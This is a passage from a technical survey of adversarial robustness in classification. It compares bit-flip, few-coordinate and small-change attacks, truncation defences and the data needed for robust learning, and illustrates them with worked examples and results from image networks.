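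$$R_k(r)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2(kt-r)^2}{k}\right)$$

for budgets below $kt$. If the opponent may flip a share $c<t$ of the informative bits, the bound is $\exp(-2k(t-c)^2)$, which vanishes as $k$ grows. With $t=0.1$, an opponent who flips 9% of the informative bits succeeds about 26% of the time at $k=1001$ but almost never at $k=100{,}000$. The tolerated share stays at 10%, and the tolerated number grows in proportion to $k$.

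Now hold the Bayes error fixed instead. Because it depends almost entirely on $kt^2$, $t$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$. An error near 2.3% corresponds to a margin $kt$ of two standard deviations, or about $\sqrt{k}$ votes:

| Informative coordinates $k$ | Each bit is right | Bayes error | Critical budget | Share of informative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2.2% | about 10 | 10% |
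| 10,000 | 51% | 2.3% | about 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 2.3% | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

The classifiers in this table are equally accurate, but the share of the input that the opponent must change is a hundred times smaller for the largest input than for the smallest. Lowering the Bayes error to one in a million requires an average vote 4.75 standard deviations above half, which raises the critical budget only from $\sqrt{k}$ to about $2.4\sqrt{k}$. The same square-root scaling holds for real-valued data with a few altered coordinates, and it appears in a bound for every classifier on binary inputs.

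At $k=10{,}000$, noise flips about 4,900 of the informative bits in a typical sample. The classifier still works because it accounts for this noise, but an opponent can make it fail by flipping only 100 more.

Between these cases, classifiers become both more accurate and more fragile as $k$ grows. If $t$ shrinks like $k^{-1/4}$, it is 0.1 at $k=10{,}000$ and 0.01 at $k=100$ million. The Bayes error is negligible at both sizes and keeps falling, while the tolerated share drops from 10% to 1%. In all these examples, the fragility comes from the weakness of the individual bits.

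### Random flips against chosen ones

Suppose that, instead of an opponent, a second source of noise flips each bit independently with probability $f$. A bit now agrees with the true pattern with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+t\right)(1-f)+\left(\tfrac12-t\right)f=\tfrac12+t(1-2f),$$

so the reliability margin shrinks from $t$ to $t(1-2f)$. Take $k=10{,}000$ and $t=0.01$. Flipping 10% of the bits at random, about a thousand of them, reduces the margin to 0.008 and raises the error from 2.3% to 5.5%. Flipping 25% at random raises it to 16%. An opponent reaches 5.5% with 20 flips, 16% with 50 flips and 50% with 100.

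A random flip hits a correct bit 51% of the time and an incorrect one 49% of the time, so on average it removes only a fiftieth of a vote. A flip chosen by the opponent removes a whole vote, so it does as much damage as about 50 random flips here, and $1/(2t)$ in general.

Testing with random flips would make this classifier look very stable. In a typical sample with 5,100 correct bits, flipping each bit with probability 10% changes the majority only about 0.4% of the time. But flipping 100 of the correct bits in the same sample produces a tie.

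Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that the same thing happens with real-valued data, and call it the paradox of apparent stability. In their simplest model, each class occupies a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. As $n$ grows, the points of a ball concentrate near the flat slice through its centre parallel to this boundary, so almost every point is about $\epsilon$ from the boundary. They prove that, with probability tending to one, the classifier is right, a change slightly longer than $\epsilon$ can fool it, and a much longer random change does not.

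When the points are spread evenly over the balls, $\epsilon=0.05$, and there are 150,528 dimensions, as in a large colour picture, the bounds imply that some change of length 0.1 fools the classifier at almost every point. But a random change of length up to 2.5 fools it with probability below $3\times10^{-7}$.

Their theorems also allow uneven distributions, with a density up to $A^n$ times that of a uniform distribution. But the accuracy bound contains the factor $A^n(1-\epsilon^2)^{n/2}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows only if $A$ is below about 1.0013 when $\epsilon=0.05$. The result therefore covers only distributions that are close to uniform in this rather strict sense, and gives little information about sharply clustered ones.

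Experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest that trained networks behave similarly. They split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small image network on each pair. For every image they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several lengths, up to ten times the length of the attack. Most of the images kept their labels. Training on images with added random noise did not make the networks much harder to attack, and it reduced their accuracy considerably.

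The two-pattern model gives a reason to expect this. Random flips in the training data lower every bit's reliability equally, so the best rule for the noisier data is still the same majority vote.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the rarity of harmful changes. They propose that a classifier should withstand all but a small share $\rho$ of the changes within the budget. Their theorem concerns two classes with normally distributed noise, linear classifiers and an l2 limit smaller than the distance from either class centre to the midpoint. Guarding against every change adds error that does not vanish as the number of coordinates $n$ grows, but for any $\rho > 0$, guarding against all but a share $\rho$ adds error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

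As in the comparison by Fawzi and colleagues, this is because most of a random change runs parallel to the boundary. With 3,072 coordinates, 99% of random changes move the input towards the boundary by less than about 4% of the budget, so a classifier withstands them if the input starts at least that far from the boundary.

A similar calculation works for bits. With $k=10{,}000$, $t=0.01$ and 100 flips, the majority vote is wrong on 2.3% of samples before any flips. On about 6% of samples, more than 1% of the choices of 100 flips make the vote wrong. On half of all samples, at least one choice does. With a million coordinates, $t=0.001$ and 1,000 flips, the 6% falls to about 3%, and the other two figures don't change.

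Robey and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value. A network trained by their method correctly classified 93.82% of unaltered test pictures. For 88.55% of the pictures, it was correct under at least 99% of random changes. Its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 0.71%. A network trained on attacked pictures correctly classified 84.38% of unaltered pictures and 47.07% of attacked ones.

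Robey and colleagues regard protection against every change as overly conservative, since it worsens a classifier's performance to guard against a few rare events. Their argument is sound if the changes come from a noisy sensor. But an opponent searches for the rare events, so their rarity protects the classifier only if the search is hard, and in the two-pattern model it is trivial.

### Does the altered input still belong to its class?

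One could object that the optimal classifier makes no mistake when an attack succeeds. With $k=10{,}000$ and $t=0.01$, a typical sample with label 1 has 5,100 votes for label 1, and a typical sample with label −1 has 4,900. Flipping 200 of the bits that vote for label 1 in the first sample gives it the same count as the second. If the opponent picks those bits at random, the result is indistinguishable from a genuine sample with label −1, so the classifier should output −1.

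The objection holds below the critical budget too. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every string its more probable label, so if flips change its answer, the new string is at least as probable under the other label. If we judge the classifier by the label that best fits the altered input, as the error-region definition does, it has no adversarial examples at any budget.

So the objection is right about the classifier, which has no defect that a better rule could fix. Whether the attack did harm depends on what determines the label. For a message on a noisy line, the label is whatever the sender chose, so the receiver ends up believing the wrong thing, however convincing the altered message is. For a photograph, the label is usually what the picture shows, so the objection has more force. If the altered picture truly shows a dog, "dog" is a fair answer.

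The similarity of the two classes also limits how far this example applies to photographs. Two independent samples with the same label differ in about 4,998 of the 10,000 informative bits, and two with different labels differ in about 5,002. The coupling pairs almost every sample with a member of the other class, so only about 200 flips can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. But in the attacks on image networks that first drew attention to the subject, people still saw the original object. If people label the altered pictures correctly, some rule withstands the attack, so the budget is below the critical one for that task and the network's failure must come from a difference between the trained network and the best rule.

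Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) analyse this kind of failure for linear rules in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. The true rule assigns labels according to a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the learned rule has its own weights. They call an attack consistent if it changes the learned rule's answer but leaves the true score, and therefore the probability of each label, unchanged.

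Write $w$ for the true weights, $\hat w$ for the learned ones and $\hat w_\perp$ for the part of $\hat w$ at right angles to $w$. A consistent attack can use only directions at right angles to $w$, since any other would change the true score. For an l2 budget of $r$, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that such an attack on the input $x$ exists if and only if

$$r\,\lVert\hat w_\perp\rVert_2\ge|\hat w\cdot x|.$$

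The right-hand side measures the learned rule's margin. The left-hand side is the furthest the opponent can shift the rule's weighted sum without changing the true score. If the learned weights point in exactly the right direction, $\hat w_\perp$ is zero and no consistent attack exists.

Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and let $a$ be the alignment of the two rules, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The theorem then makes the probability that a random input has a consistent attack

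$$2\Phi\left(r\sqrt{n(1-a^2)}\right)-1.$$

For any fixed budget, the fraction of inputs with a consistent attack tends to one as $n$ grows, unless the alignment is perfect. For example, a learned rule with an alignment of 0.99 disagrees with the true rule on only 4.5% of inputs. But with a budget of a tenth of the input's length, the formula gives a consistent attack for 57% of inputs at 3,072 coordinates and for practically all of them at 150,528.

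Restricting the opponent to consistent attacks helps the classifier. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, when the true labels are noiseless, the restriction has the same effect on the error as multiplying the attack budget by a fixed factor. For an l2 limit that factor is $\sqrt{1-a^2}$, where $a$ is the alignment, so at an alignment of 0.99 a consistent attack needs about seven times the budget of an unrestricted one for the same success rate. They also prove formulas for the errors of rules trained on a given number of samples per coordinate. The error under consistent attacks falls faster with more data than the ordinary robust error.

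They describe consistent attacks as an irreducible statistical phenomenon, because with a fixed number of samples per coordinate, even the best possible learner cannot align perfectly with continuously varying weights. They note an exception for weights that take only a few values or are mostly zero, which a learner may recover exactly with enough data. The weights in the two-pattern model take only a few values, since each coordinate is evidence for one label, evidence for the other, or uninformative.

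They require the true score to stay exactly the same, which is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, so their figures are lower bounds on the harm that label-preserving attacks can do. Their exact results also assume a linear true rule and normally distributed data, neither of which holds for an image network.

A short calculation gives a version for bits. Suppose a learner has correctly identified all 10,000 informative coordinates, with $t=0.01$, but also lets 100 uninformative coordinates vote, half of them the wrong way round. Its error without attack is 2.33%, against 2.28% for the optimal rule, a difference no ordinary accuracy test would reveal. In a typical sample, about 50 of the uninformative bits vote for the true label. An opponent who flips those 50 shifts the lead by 100 votes and raises the error to 16%. The flips change no informative bits, so the optimal rule's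 answer and the probability of each label stay the same.

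## Real-valued data with a few coordinates changed at will

A bit has only one wrong value, which limits the damage that changing it can do. Many inputs are instead measurements, such as the brightness of a pixel, which an attacker can change to any number. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, worked out what the best classifier can do against such an attacker when the noise is normally distributed. They extended the result to other kinds of noise in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*.

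The later paper has the simpler model. The label $y$ is again 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the $n$ coordinates is

$$x_i = y\mu + z_i,\qquad \mu=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},$$

where the $z_i$ are independent draws from a known noise distribution with mean 0. Every coordinate is informative, so $k=n$. The signal shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ to keep the Bayes error fixed as coordinates are added, as in the two-pattern model when $t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the Bayes error is $\Phi(-c)$. With $c=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, each coordinate is shifted by only 0.02 and the Bayes error is 2.3%, the same as for 10,000 bits that are each right 51% of the time.

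The opponent has the same knowledge as before but may now set up to $r$ coordinates to any real numbers.

### Why a weighted sum fails at once

With normal noise the Bayes-optimal classifier adds up the coordinates and answers with the sign of the total. It is a linear classifier, meaning one that compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. Any such classifier fails against a single change. The opponent picks a coordinate with non-zero weight and makes it so large, or so negative, that it outweighs all the others together. The classifier is then wrong on every sample. (Delgosha and colleagues give the robust error of linear classifiers as one half, but that holds only for a rule that ignores all the coordinates and always gives the same answer.)

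A majority vote over bits has no such weakness, because each flip changes only one vote. The evidence from one coordinate is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two labels, or of its densities for real-valued data. For a bit, this is plus or minus the weight of its vote. For a coordinate $x$ with normal noise of standard deviation 1, it is $2\mu x$, which has no upper limit. With $\mu=0.02$, a coordinate of 1,000 has a log-likelihood ratio of 40, enough to outweigh the rest of any ordinary sample, although such a value would practically never occur under either label.

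The Bayes-optimal classifier is easy to break under normal noise because the normal distribution has very thin tails. The logistic distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails. Its log-likelihood ratio is bounded, as it is for bits, and never exceeds $2\mu$ in size when the scale is 1. With logistic noise, the unmodified Bayes-optimal classifier therefore withstands a number of changes proportional to $\sqrt n$.

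### Discarding the extremes

The remedy in both papers is truncation, an old idea from robust statistics:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of every coordinate.
2. Sort the ratios and discard the $r$ largest and the $r$ smallest.
3. Add up the rest and answer with the sign of the total.

Take ten coordinates with normal noise and $\mu=0.5$, so that the log-likelihood ratio $2\mu x$ is simply $x$. A sample with label 1 might be

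$$1.9,\; 1.2,\; 0.9,\; 0.8,\; 0.6,\; 0.4,\; 0.3,\; -0.1,\; -0.4,\; -0.7.$$

The total is 4.9, so the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs 1. If the opponent replaces the 1.9 with −100, the total drops to −97 and the output is wrong. Truncation with $r=1$ discards the −100 and the 1.2, and the other eight numbers add up to 1.8, so the output is still 1. Replacing the 1.9 with −1,000,000 would give the same result, since truncation would discard that too.

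The attack isn't free of effect, though. Truncating the unaltered list would have left a total of 3.7. By replacing a large number with a very small one, the opponent also makes the classifier throw away a second large number. The best attack replaces the largest values first:

| Changes $r$ | Values replaced by −100 | Total of all ten | Total after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.9 | 4.9 |
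| 1 | 1.9 | −97.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.9, 1.2 | −198.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9, 1.2, 0.9 | −299.1 | −0.9 |

The truncated classifier is still correct after two changes here but fails at three. Making $r$ changes can move each number in the sorted list by at most $r$ places, so the truncated total is at least the original total minus its $2r$ largest terms. For two changes, this bound is $4.9-(1.9+1.2+0.9+0.8)=0.1$, as in the table. The papers prove a looser bound, in which the loss is at most $8r$ times the size of the largest term.

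### The square-root threshold

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* proves that, as $n$ grows with $c$ fixed, if the budget stays below $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon>0$, the robust error of the truncated classifier tends to the Bayes error, as if there were no opponent. If the budget exceeds $n^{1/2+\epsilon}$, the robust error of every classifier tends to at least one half. The theorem assumes that the noise density is positive everywhere and smooth, with some limits on how wildly its logarithm varies. Any density that is the exponential of a polynomial qualifies, including the normal.

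The first half of the theorem follows from the size of the individual terms. Each log-likelihood ratio is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and even the largest of the $n$ exceeds this only by a power of $\log n$. With truncation, the adversary can change the sum by at most a constant times $r$ of these terms, which tends to zero if $r$ is below $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$. The full sum approaches a normal distribution with a fixed mean and variance, so such a small change hardly ever flips its sign.

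The second half describes an attack in which the opponent uses a coupling, as in the argument for bits, but applies it to each coordinate separately. With normal noise, the opponent leaves alone any coordinate that points towards the wrong label. If a coordinate $x$ points towards the right label, the opponent keeps it with probability $e^{-2\mu|x|}$ and otherwise overwrites it with a random number between −1 and 1. Afterwards the coordinate has the same distribution under both labels, so it is useless to any classifier. Each coordinate is overwritten with probability about $0.8\mu$, so the opponent changes about $0.8c\sqrt n$ coordinates on average. A budget of $n^{1/2+\epsilon}$ is almost always enough when $n$ is large.

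The scale is the same as for bits with a fixed Bayes error. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, gives the constant for normal noise. Two samples from different classes, coupled coordinate by coordinate, differ in about $0.8c\sqrt n$ places. As with bits, the critical budget is at most about half that number, $0.4c\sqrt n$. A crude classifier that replaces each coordinate with its sign and takes a majority vote reaches the same figure. Each vote is right with probability about $\tfrac12+0.4\mu$, so its critical budget is $n\times0.4\mu=0.4c\sqrt n$. For bits with the same Bayes error, the critical budget is $0.5c\sqrt n$.

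With $c=2$ and 10,000 coordinates, the critical budget is therefore about 80 changes, against 100 for bits. The following errors are approximate calculations for this case:

| Changes $r$ | Sum of all coordinates | Truncated sum | Majority vote of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 21% | 12% |
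| 40 | 100% | 58% | 21% |
| 80 | 100% | 98% | 50% |

The table shows that $n = 10{,}000$ is still far from the large-$n$ limit. Ten changes are only a tenth of $\sqrt n$, but they nearly quadruple the error of the truncated sum. From ten changes on, the sign vote is better. However, the sign vote ignores how large each coordinate is, so its error without an attack stays at 5.5% for every large $n$. The truncated sum improves slowly as $n$ grows. With 100 million coordinates and 100 changes, which is $n^{1/4}$ changes just like ten among 10,000, its error is 2.8%.

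*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* concludes that there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy in this setting. This is true if budgets are distinguished only by their power of $n$, as they are in the theorem. But if the budget is $c\sqrt n$, the error rises smoothly from the Bayes error to one half as $c$ grows, as it does for bits.

### When some coordinates are stronger than others

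The 2021 paper allows each coordinate its own signal $\mu_i$ and noise level $\sigma_i$, but only the strength $\nu_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$ matters. Delgosha and colleagues scale the strengths so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the Bayes error $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. Their classifier, FilTrun, first drops a set of coordinates chosen without using the sample (filtration), then applies truncation as before to the rest.

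Dropping informative coordinates seems perverse, but the strongest ones are the cheapest to attack. A coordinate contributes $\nu_i^2$ to the classifier's information, and the opponent needs to overwrite it with a probability of only about $0.8\nu_i$. Erasing a given amount of information therefore takes fewer changes when it sits in a few strong coordinates than when it is spread over many weak ones. Delgosha and colleagues prove that for independent coordinates the opponent's best policy is, up to logarithmic factors, to erase the strongest coordinates first, and that the classifier's best policy is to give up those same coordinates in advance. If the strongest coordinates hold a share $s$ of the information, an opponent whose budget is about the sum of their strengths can raise the error to

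$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{1-s}\right)$$

and no further.

One of their examples has a single coordinate of strength $n^{-1/3}$ and $n-1$ coordinates of strength close to $n^{-1/2}$. They report that FilTrun neutralizes budgets up to about $n^{1/3}$ if it keeps the strong coordinate and up to about $n^{1/2}$ if it drops that coordinate. The $n^{1/3}$ figure comes from their bound, which treats every term as being as large as the largest. By the sharper bound above, the damage is at most the sum of the $2r$ largest terms, and only one of these can come from the strong coordinate. Truncation alone therefore neutralizes budgets up to about $n^{1/2}$ in this example too.

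In another of their examples, filtration does matter and the threshold disappears. They divide $n=2^m-1$ coordinates into $m$ blocks of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each block contains the same share $1/m$ of the information, spread evenly over its coordinates. With $m=20$ there are about a million coordinates. The first has a strength of 0.22 and alone gives the right label 59% of the time. Each of the half million coordinates in the last block alone gives the right label about 50.01% of the time, but together they contain exactly as much information as the first.

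The first ten blocks contain 1,023 coordinates and half the information. Their strengths add up to about 17, so the opponent erases them with about 13 changes on average. Erasing the other half of the information, in the remaining million coordinates, takes about 430 more. Each further block costs about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the opponent gains ground steadily as the budget rises, and there is no point at which the attack suddenly succeeds. With a budget of $n^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most one half, the opponent can erase a share $2\alpha$ of the information, and the optimal robust error tends to

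$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{1-2\alpha}\right).$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the square root that the theorem requires. The limit is 15.9% at $\alpha=0$, 24% at $\alpha=\tfrac14$, 33% at $\alpha=0.4$ and 50% at $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

In this example the classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness. Suppose the opponent may change ten of the million coordinates. By direct calculation, truncation alone does worse than guessing, because the 20 largest terms typically add up to about one and a half times the average total. If FilTrun first drops the 8,191 strongest coordinates, its error under attack is about 37%. But dropping them discards 65% of the information, which raises its error without an attack from 15.9% to 28%.

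These results all assume independent noise. For correlated coordinates, Delgosha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the optimal robust error but leave open whether the bounds match.

Choosing which coordinates to drop can also take a lot of computation. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* that a separate filtration step is unnecessary when the noise is normal and independent. Choosing the weights in the truncated sum to minimize the robust error is enough, because the classifier can give a vulnerable coordinate little or no weight. The best weights depend on the distribution, which is usually unknown. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) showed in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* that these weights can be learned from samples, whatever the distribution.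 By their bound, the number of samples needed grows at most roughly like $nr\log n$. The proof assumes that the learner can find the worst possible change to every training sample, which is a hard search problem for large $r$.

### Image networks and a handful of pixels

Before any of these theorems, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that a network with $m$ classes should be vulnerable to changes in only about $m$ coordinates. Their argument covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a very large number of regions, and within each region the $m$ class scores are linear functions of the input.

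Gradually blending a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 3 moves the network's ten scores along a path that ends at the scores of the 3. One can try to follow the same path by starting again from the 7 and changing only ten pixels, chosen arbitrarily. Within one region, the ten scores depend linearly on these ten pixels, so one can normally solve for the small pixel changes that move the scores a little way along the path. At the border of the region the linear function changes, and one solves again. The changes may become large, but they always fall on the same ten pixels, so the Hamming distance stays at ten. Sometimes the procedure gets stuck at a border, and freeing an eleventh pixel lets it continue. With eleven pixels changed, the 7 gets exactly the same scores as the 3.

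Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer that classified 95.72% of MNIST digits correctly. They found a set of 11 of the 784 pixels that they could change in different ways to turn a 7 into any of the other nine digits. They found no such set of ten pixels. They predicted that training on attacked pictures would not remove adversarial examples, because the network would still be piecewise linear with the same number of classes.

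The argument has two weak points. It lets a pixel take any real value, however far outside the range of an image file, which is also what allows a single coordinate to defeat a linear classifier. It also needs the free pixels to keep influencing the scores in every region on the way, and piecewise linearity alone does not guarantee this. A truncated sum is piecewise linear, and ReLU units can compute it exactly, but a coordinate with an extreme value has no influence on it. The later papers on truncation cite Shamir and colleagues for the claim that every piecewise linear classifier fails under this kind of attack. That claim is too strong. The argument describes what to expect from networks trained in the ordinary way.

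Beliaev and colleagues tried truncation in neural networks by replacing the weighted sums in the first layer with sums that drop the ten largest and ten smallest terms. They trained on attacked pictures and allowed changed pixels to lie far outside the normal range. On MNIST, an ordinary network trained in the same way misclassified every attacked picture, even when the attacker could change only one pixel. The truncated network correctly classified 98.73% of unaltered digits, 92.97% with three changed pixels and 58.79% with eight.

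Beliaev and colleagues used VGG-19, a larger network for which they had no theory, on CIFAR-10-sized colour pictures and applied truncation before its first layer. With eight changed pixels, accuracy was 53.13% with truncation and 26.36% without. Truncation lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than half a percentage point. These figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. When the number of attempts per picture was raised from 300 to 5,000, the accuracy of the truncated MNIST network at eight pixels fell from 85.94% to 58.79%, and a longer search might have lowered it further.

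The range of values allowed for the changed pixels can also matter. One attack on an ordinary VGG network needed to change a median of only two or three pixels, whether or not their values could leave the normal range. But Beliaev and colleagues also tested an older defence for MNIST that withstood a median of 22 changed pixels when values stayed in the normal range and only one when they did not.

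More recent work keeps every pixel within the normal range. A changed pixel may take any colour and counts as one change, although three values are altered. The strongest measurements are in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which runs a new attack alongside the three attacks of the previous standard test. In the table below, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. CIFAR-10 pictures have 1,024 pixels, and ImageNet pictures, which are photographs in 1,000 classes, have 50,176.

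| Network | Data | Pixels changed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Nine networks trained against small changes to all pixels | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.6–11.1% |
| ResNet-18, trained against few-pixel changes (sAT) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained against few-pixel changes (sTRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 56.3% |
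| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 20 | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 50 | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 100 | 0.3% |
| Four networks trained against small changes to all pixels | ImageNet | 50 | 3.2–23.4% |

Changing ten pixels, or 1% of the picture, defeats the standard CIFAR-10 network almost every time. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture. The ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 picture, but reducing the standard network's accuracy to 5% takes between four and ten times as many changes. If the number of changes grew with the square root of the number of pixels, it would be seven times as many. This is weak evidence for a square-root law, because the two networks differ in architecture and number of classes, and photographs look nothing like independent weak signals.

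Training against a different kind of attack helps only a little. The nine CIFAR-10 networks in the third row were trained to withstand faint changes spread over the whole image, but changing 20 pixels still makes them misclassify roughly 90% or more of images.

Training directly against few-pixel changes helps much more, although the results depend on how thorough the training attack is. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, compared training attacks with one and 20 steps per picture for two methods, sAT and sTRADES. Both methods train on attacked pictures, and sTRADES also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures. Accuracy against 20 changed pixels was 36.2% for sAT and 61.7% for sTRADES with 20-step training attacks, but fell to 0.0% and 31.0% with one-step attacks.

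One network trained with one-step sAT classified 90.4% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack used in its training, but none under the full test. Zhong and colleagues traced the failure to the one-step attack's poor choice of pixels. The network learns to handle changes to those pixels but remains vulnerable to changes elsewhere. Adjusting the size of the changes does not help, although it is the usual remedy when training against faint changes to the whole picture.

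The choice of attack matters just as much in testing. The sAT network classified 75% of pictures correctly under a gradient-based attack alone, but only 31.9% under the four attacks together. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on the sAT and sTRADES networks, the gradient ranks pixels in a misleading order when the attack gives a pixel a completely new colour. Each accuracy in the table is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

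The sTRADES result nevertheless counts against the 2019 prediction, at least for pixels within the normal range. Twenty pixels contain 60 coordinates, far more than the 11 needed for ten classes in Shamir and colleagues' argument, yet the best current attacks still fail on more than half of the pictures. People would probably still recognize most pictures with 20 changed pixels, so the near-total failure of standard networks when ten pixels are changed is a fault of the networks.

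## Small changes to every coordinate: thresholding, weak features and the need for data

The most common test of image networks allows a small change to every value, typically at most 8/255, rather than large changes to twenty pixels. In the two-pattern model, such an attack does no harm to a classifier that rounds its inputs. In models that look almost the same, it greatly reduces accuracy or greatly increases the training data needed.

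### Rounding undoes the attack

Each coordinate of a two-pattern sample is +1 or −1. Suppose the opponent now has an l-infinity budget, so it may move every coordinate by up to $r$. If $r$ is below 1, no coordinate can change sign. A classifier can then recover the original sample exactly by replacing each coordinate with its sign, and take the usual majority vote.

Shaeiri and colleagues prove that this is the optimal robust classifier and that its robust error equals the Bayes error for every $r$ below 1. At $r=1$ the opponent can set every coordinate to 0, which makes all samples identical, so no classifier beats guessing. The robust error therefore jumps from the Bayes error to one half at $r=1$, whereas under flips it rose gradually.

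On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the two values are 1 apart instead of 2, so the jump comes at a change of 0.5, about sixteen times the usual 8/255.

Without the rounding, small changes to every coordinate can fool a classifier. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses one that adds up the raw coordinates, where the two classes have opposite patterns and each bit is right 51% of the time. Each coordinate leans towards the true label by $0.51-0.49=0.02$ on average (the paper has 0.01). An opponent who moves every coordinate by slightly more than 0.02 can therefore cancel the sum's average lead. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this change is 0.01, or less than 3/255. Random changes of the same size hardly affect the sum.

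Choosing better weights does not help much. For any fixed budget between 0.02 and 1, the robust error of every linear classifier stays above some positive constant however many coordinates there are, while the error of the rounded vote falls exponentially. Linear classifiers also face a trade-off. With $r=0.5$, a classifier that reads one coordinate and ignores the rest is wrong 49% of the time, with or without an attack, because a change of 0.5 can't reverse a sign. A sum of three coordinates has a slightly lower ordinary error, 48.5%. But the opponent can now shift the sum by 1.5, so it survives only if all three bits are right, and the robust error is 87%. Nakkiran proves that for any equally weighted sum of some of the coordinates,

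$$(\text{robust error})+(\text{ordinary error})^{\gamma}\ge 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends only on the budget. As the ordinary error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%. Rounding first removes this trade-off completely.

### Learning the pattern from samples

The analysis so far assumes that the patterns are known. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many labelled samples an algorithm needs to learn them, again for two opposite patterns.

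Without an attack, one sample can be enough. The learner takes a single labelled sample, reverses every bit if the label is −1, and uses the result as if it were the pattern for label 1. This is a poor copy. With $n=10{,}000$ and $t=0.076$, it is wrong in 42% of the coordinates. A new sample agrees with the copy in a given coordinate if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$\left(\tfrac12+t\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12-t\right)^2=\tfrac12+2t^2,$$

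or 51.2%. A vote among 10,000 coordinates that are each right 51.2% of the time is wrong only about 1% of the time. Using a noisy copy thus shrinks the reliability margin from $t$ to $2t^2$, and the error stays small if $2t^2\sqrt n$ is large enough, meaning that $t$ must be at least some constant times $n^{-1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single sample then gives an error of at most 1% with high probability.

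If the learner also rounds each new input, the same single sample gives the same 1% error against any l-infinity budget below 1.

A learner that outputs a linear classifier without rounding needs many more samples. In the example, the sum built from the one-sample copy leans towards the true label by only $4t^2=0.023$ per coordinate, so changing every coordinate by 0.023 cancels the lean. A sum built from the true pattern leans by $2t=0.152$, and averaging several samples brings the weights closer to that pattern. By a rough calculation, about 20 samples are enough to withstand a change of 0.076 with an error of 1%. With 100 million coordinates, $t=0.0076$ and a change of 0.0076, it takes about 900 samples, although one is still enough if there is no attack.

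Schmidt and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for linear classifiers. With $t$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, a linear classifier learned from fewer than about $r^2n/\log n$ samples has a robust error close to one half. This bound holds only for budgets $r$ below $3t$. Above $3t$, no linear classifier has a robust error below one sixth, even with unlimited data. Since $3t$ shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the bound on the number of samples grows at most like $\sqrt n/\log n$, rather than in proportion to $n$.

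### Normal noise, where nothing replaces rounding

Schmidt and colleagues' other model has real-valued coordinates. Each sample is $y\theta$ plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, where $y$ is the label and $\theta$ is an unknown pattern of $n$ real numbers with a typical size of 1. They let $\sigma$ grow like $n^{1/4}$, which makes ordinary learning about as easy as in the binary model. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=6.5$, the sign of a single coordinate matches that of $y\theta$ about 56% of the time, and one labelled sample again gives an error of about 1%.

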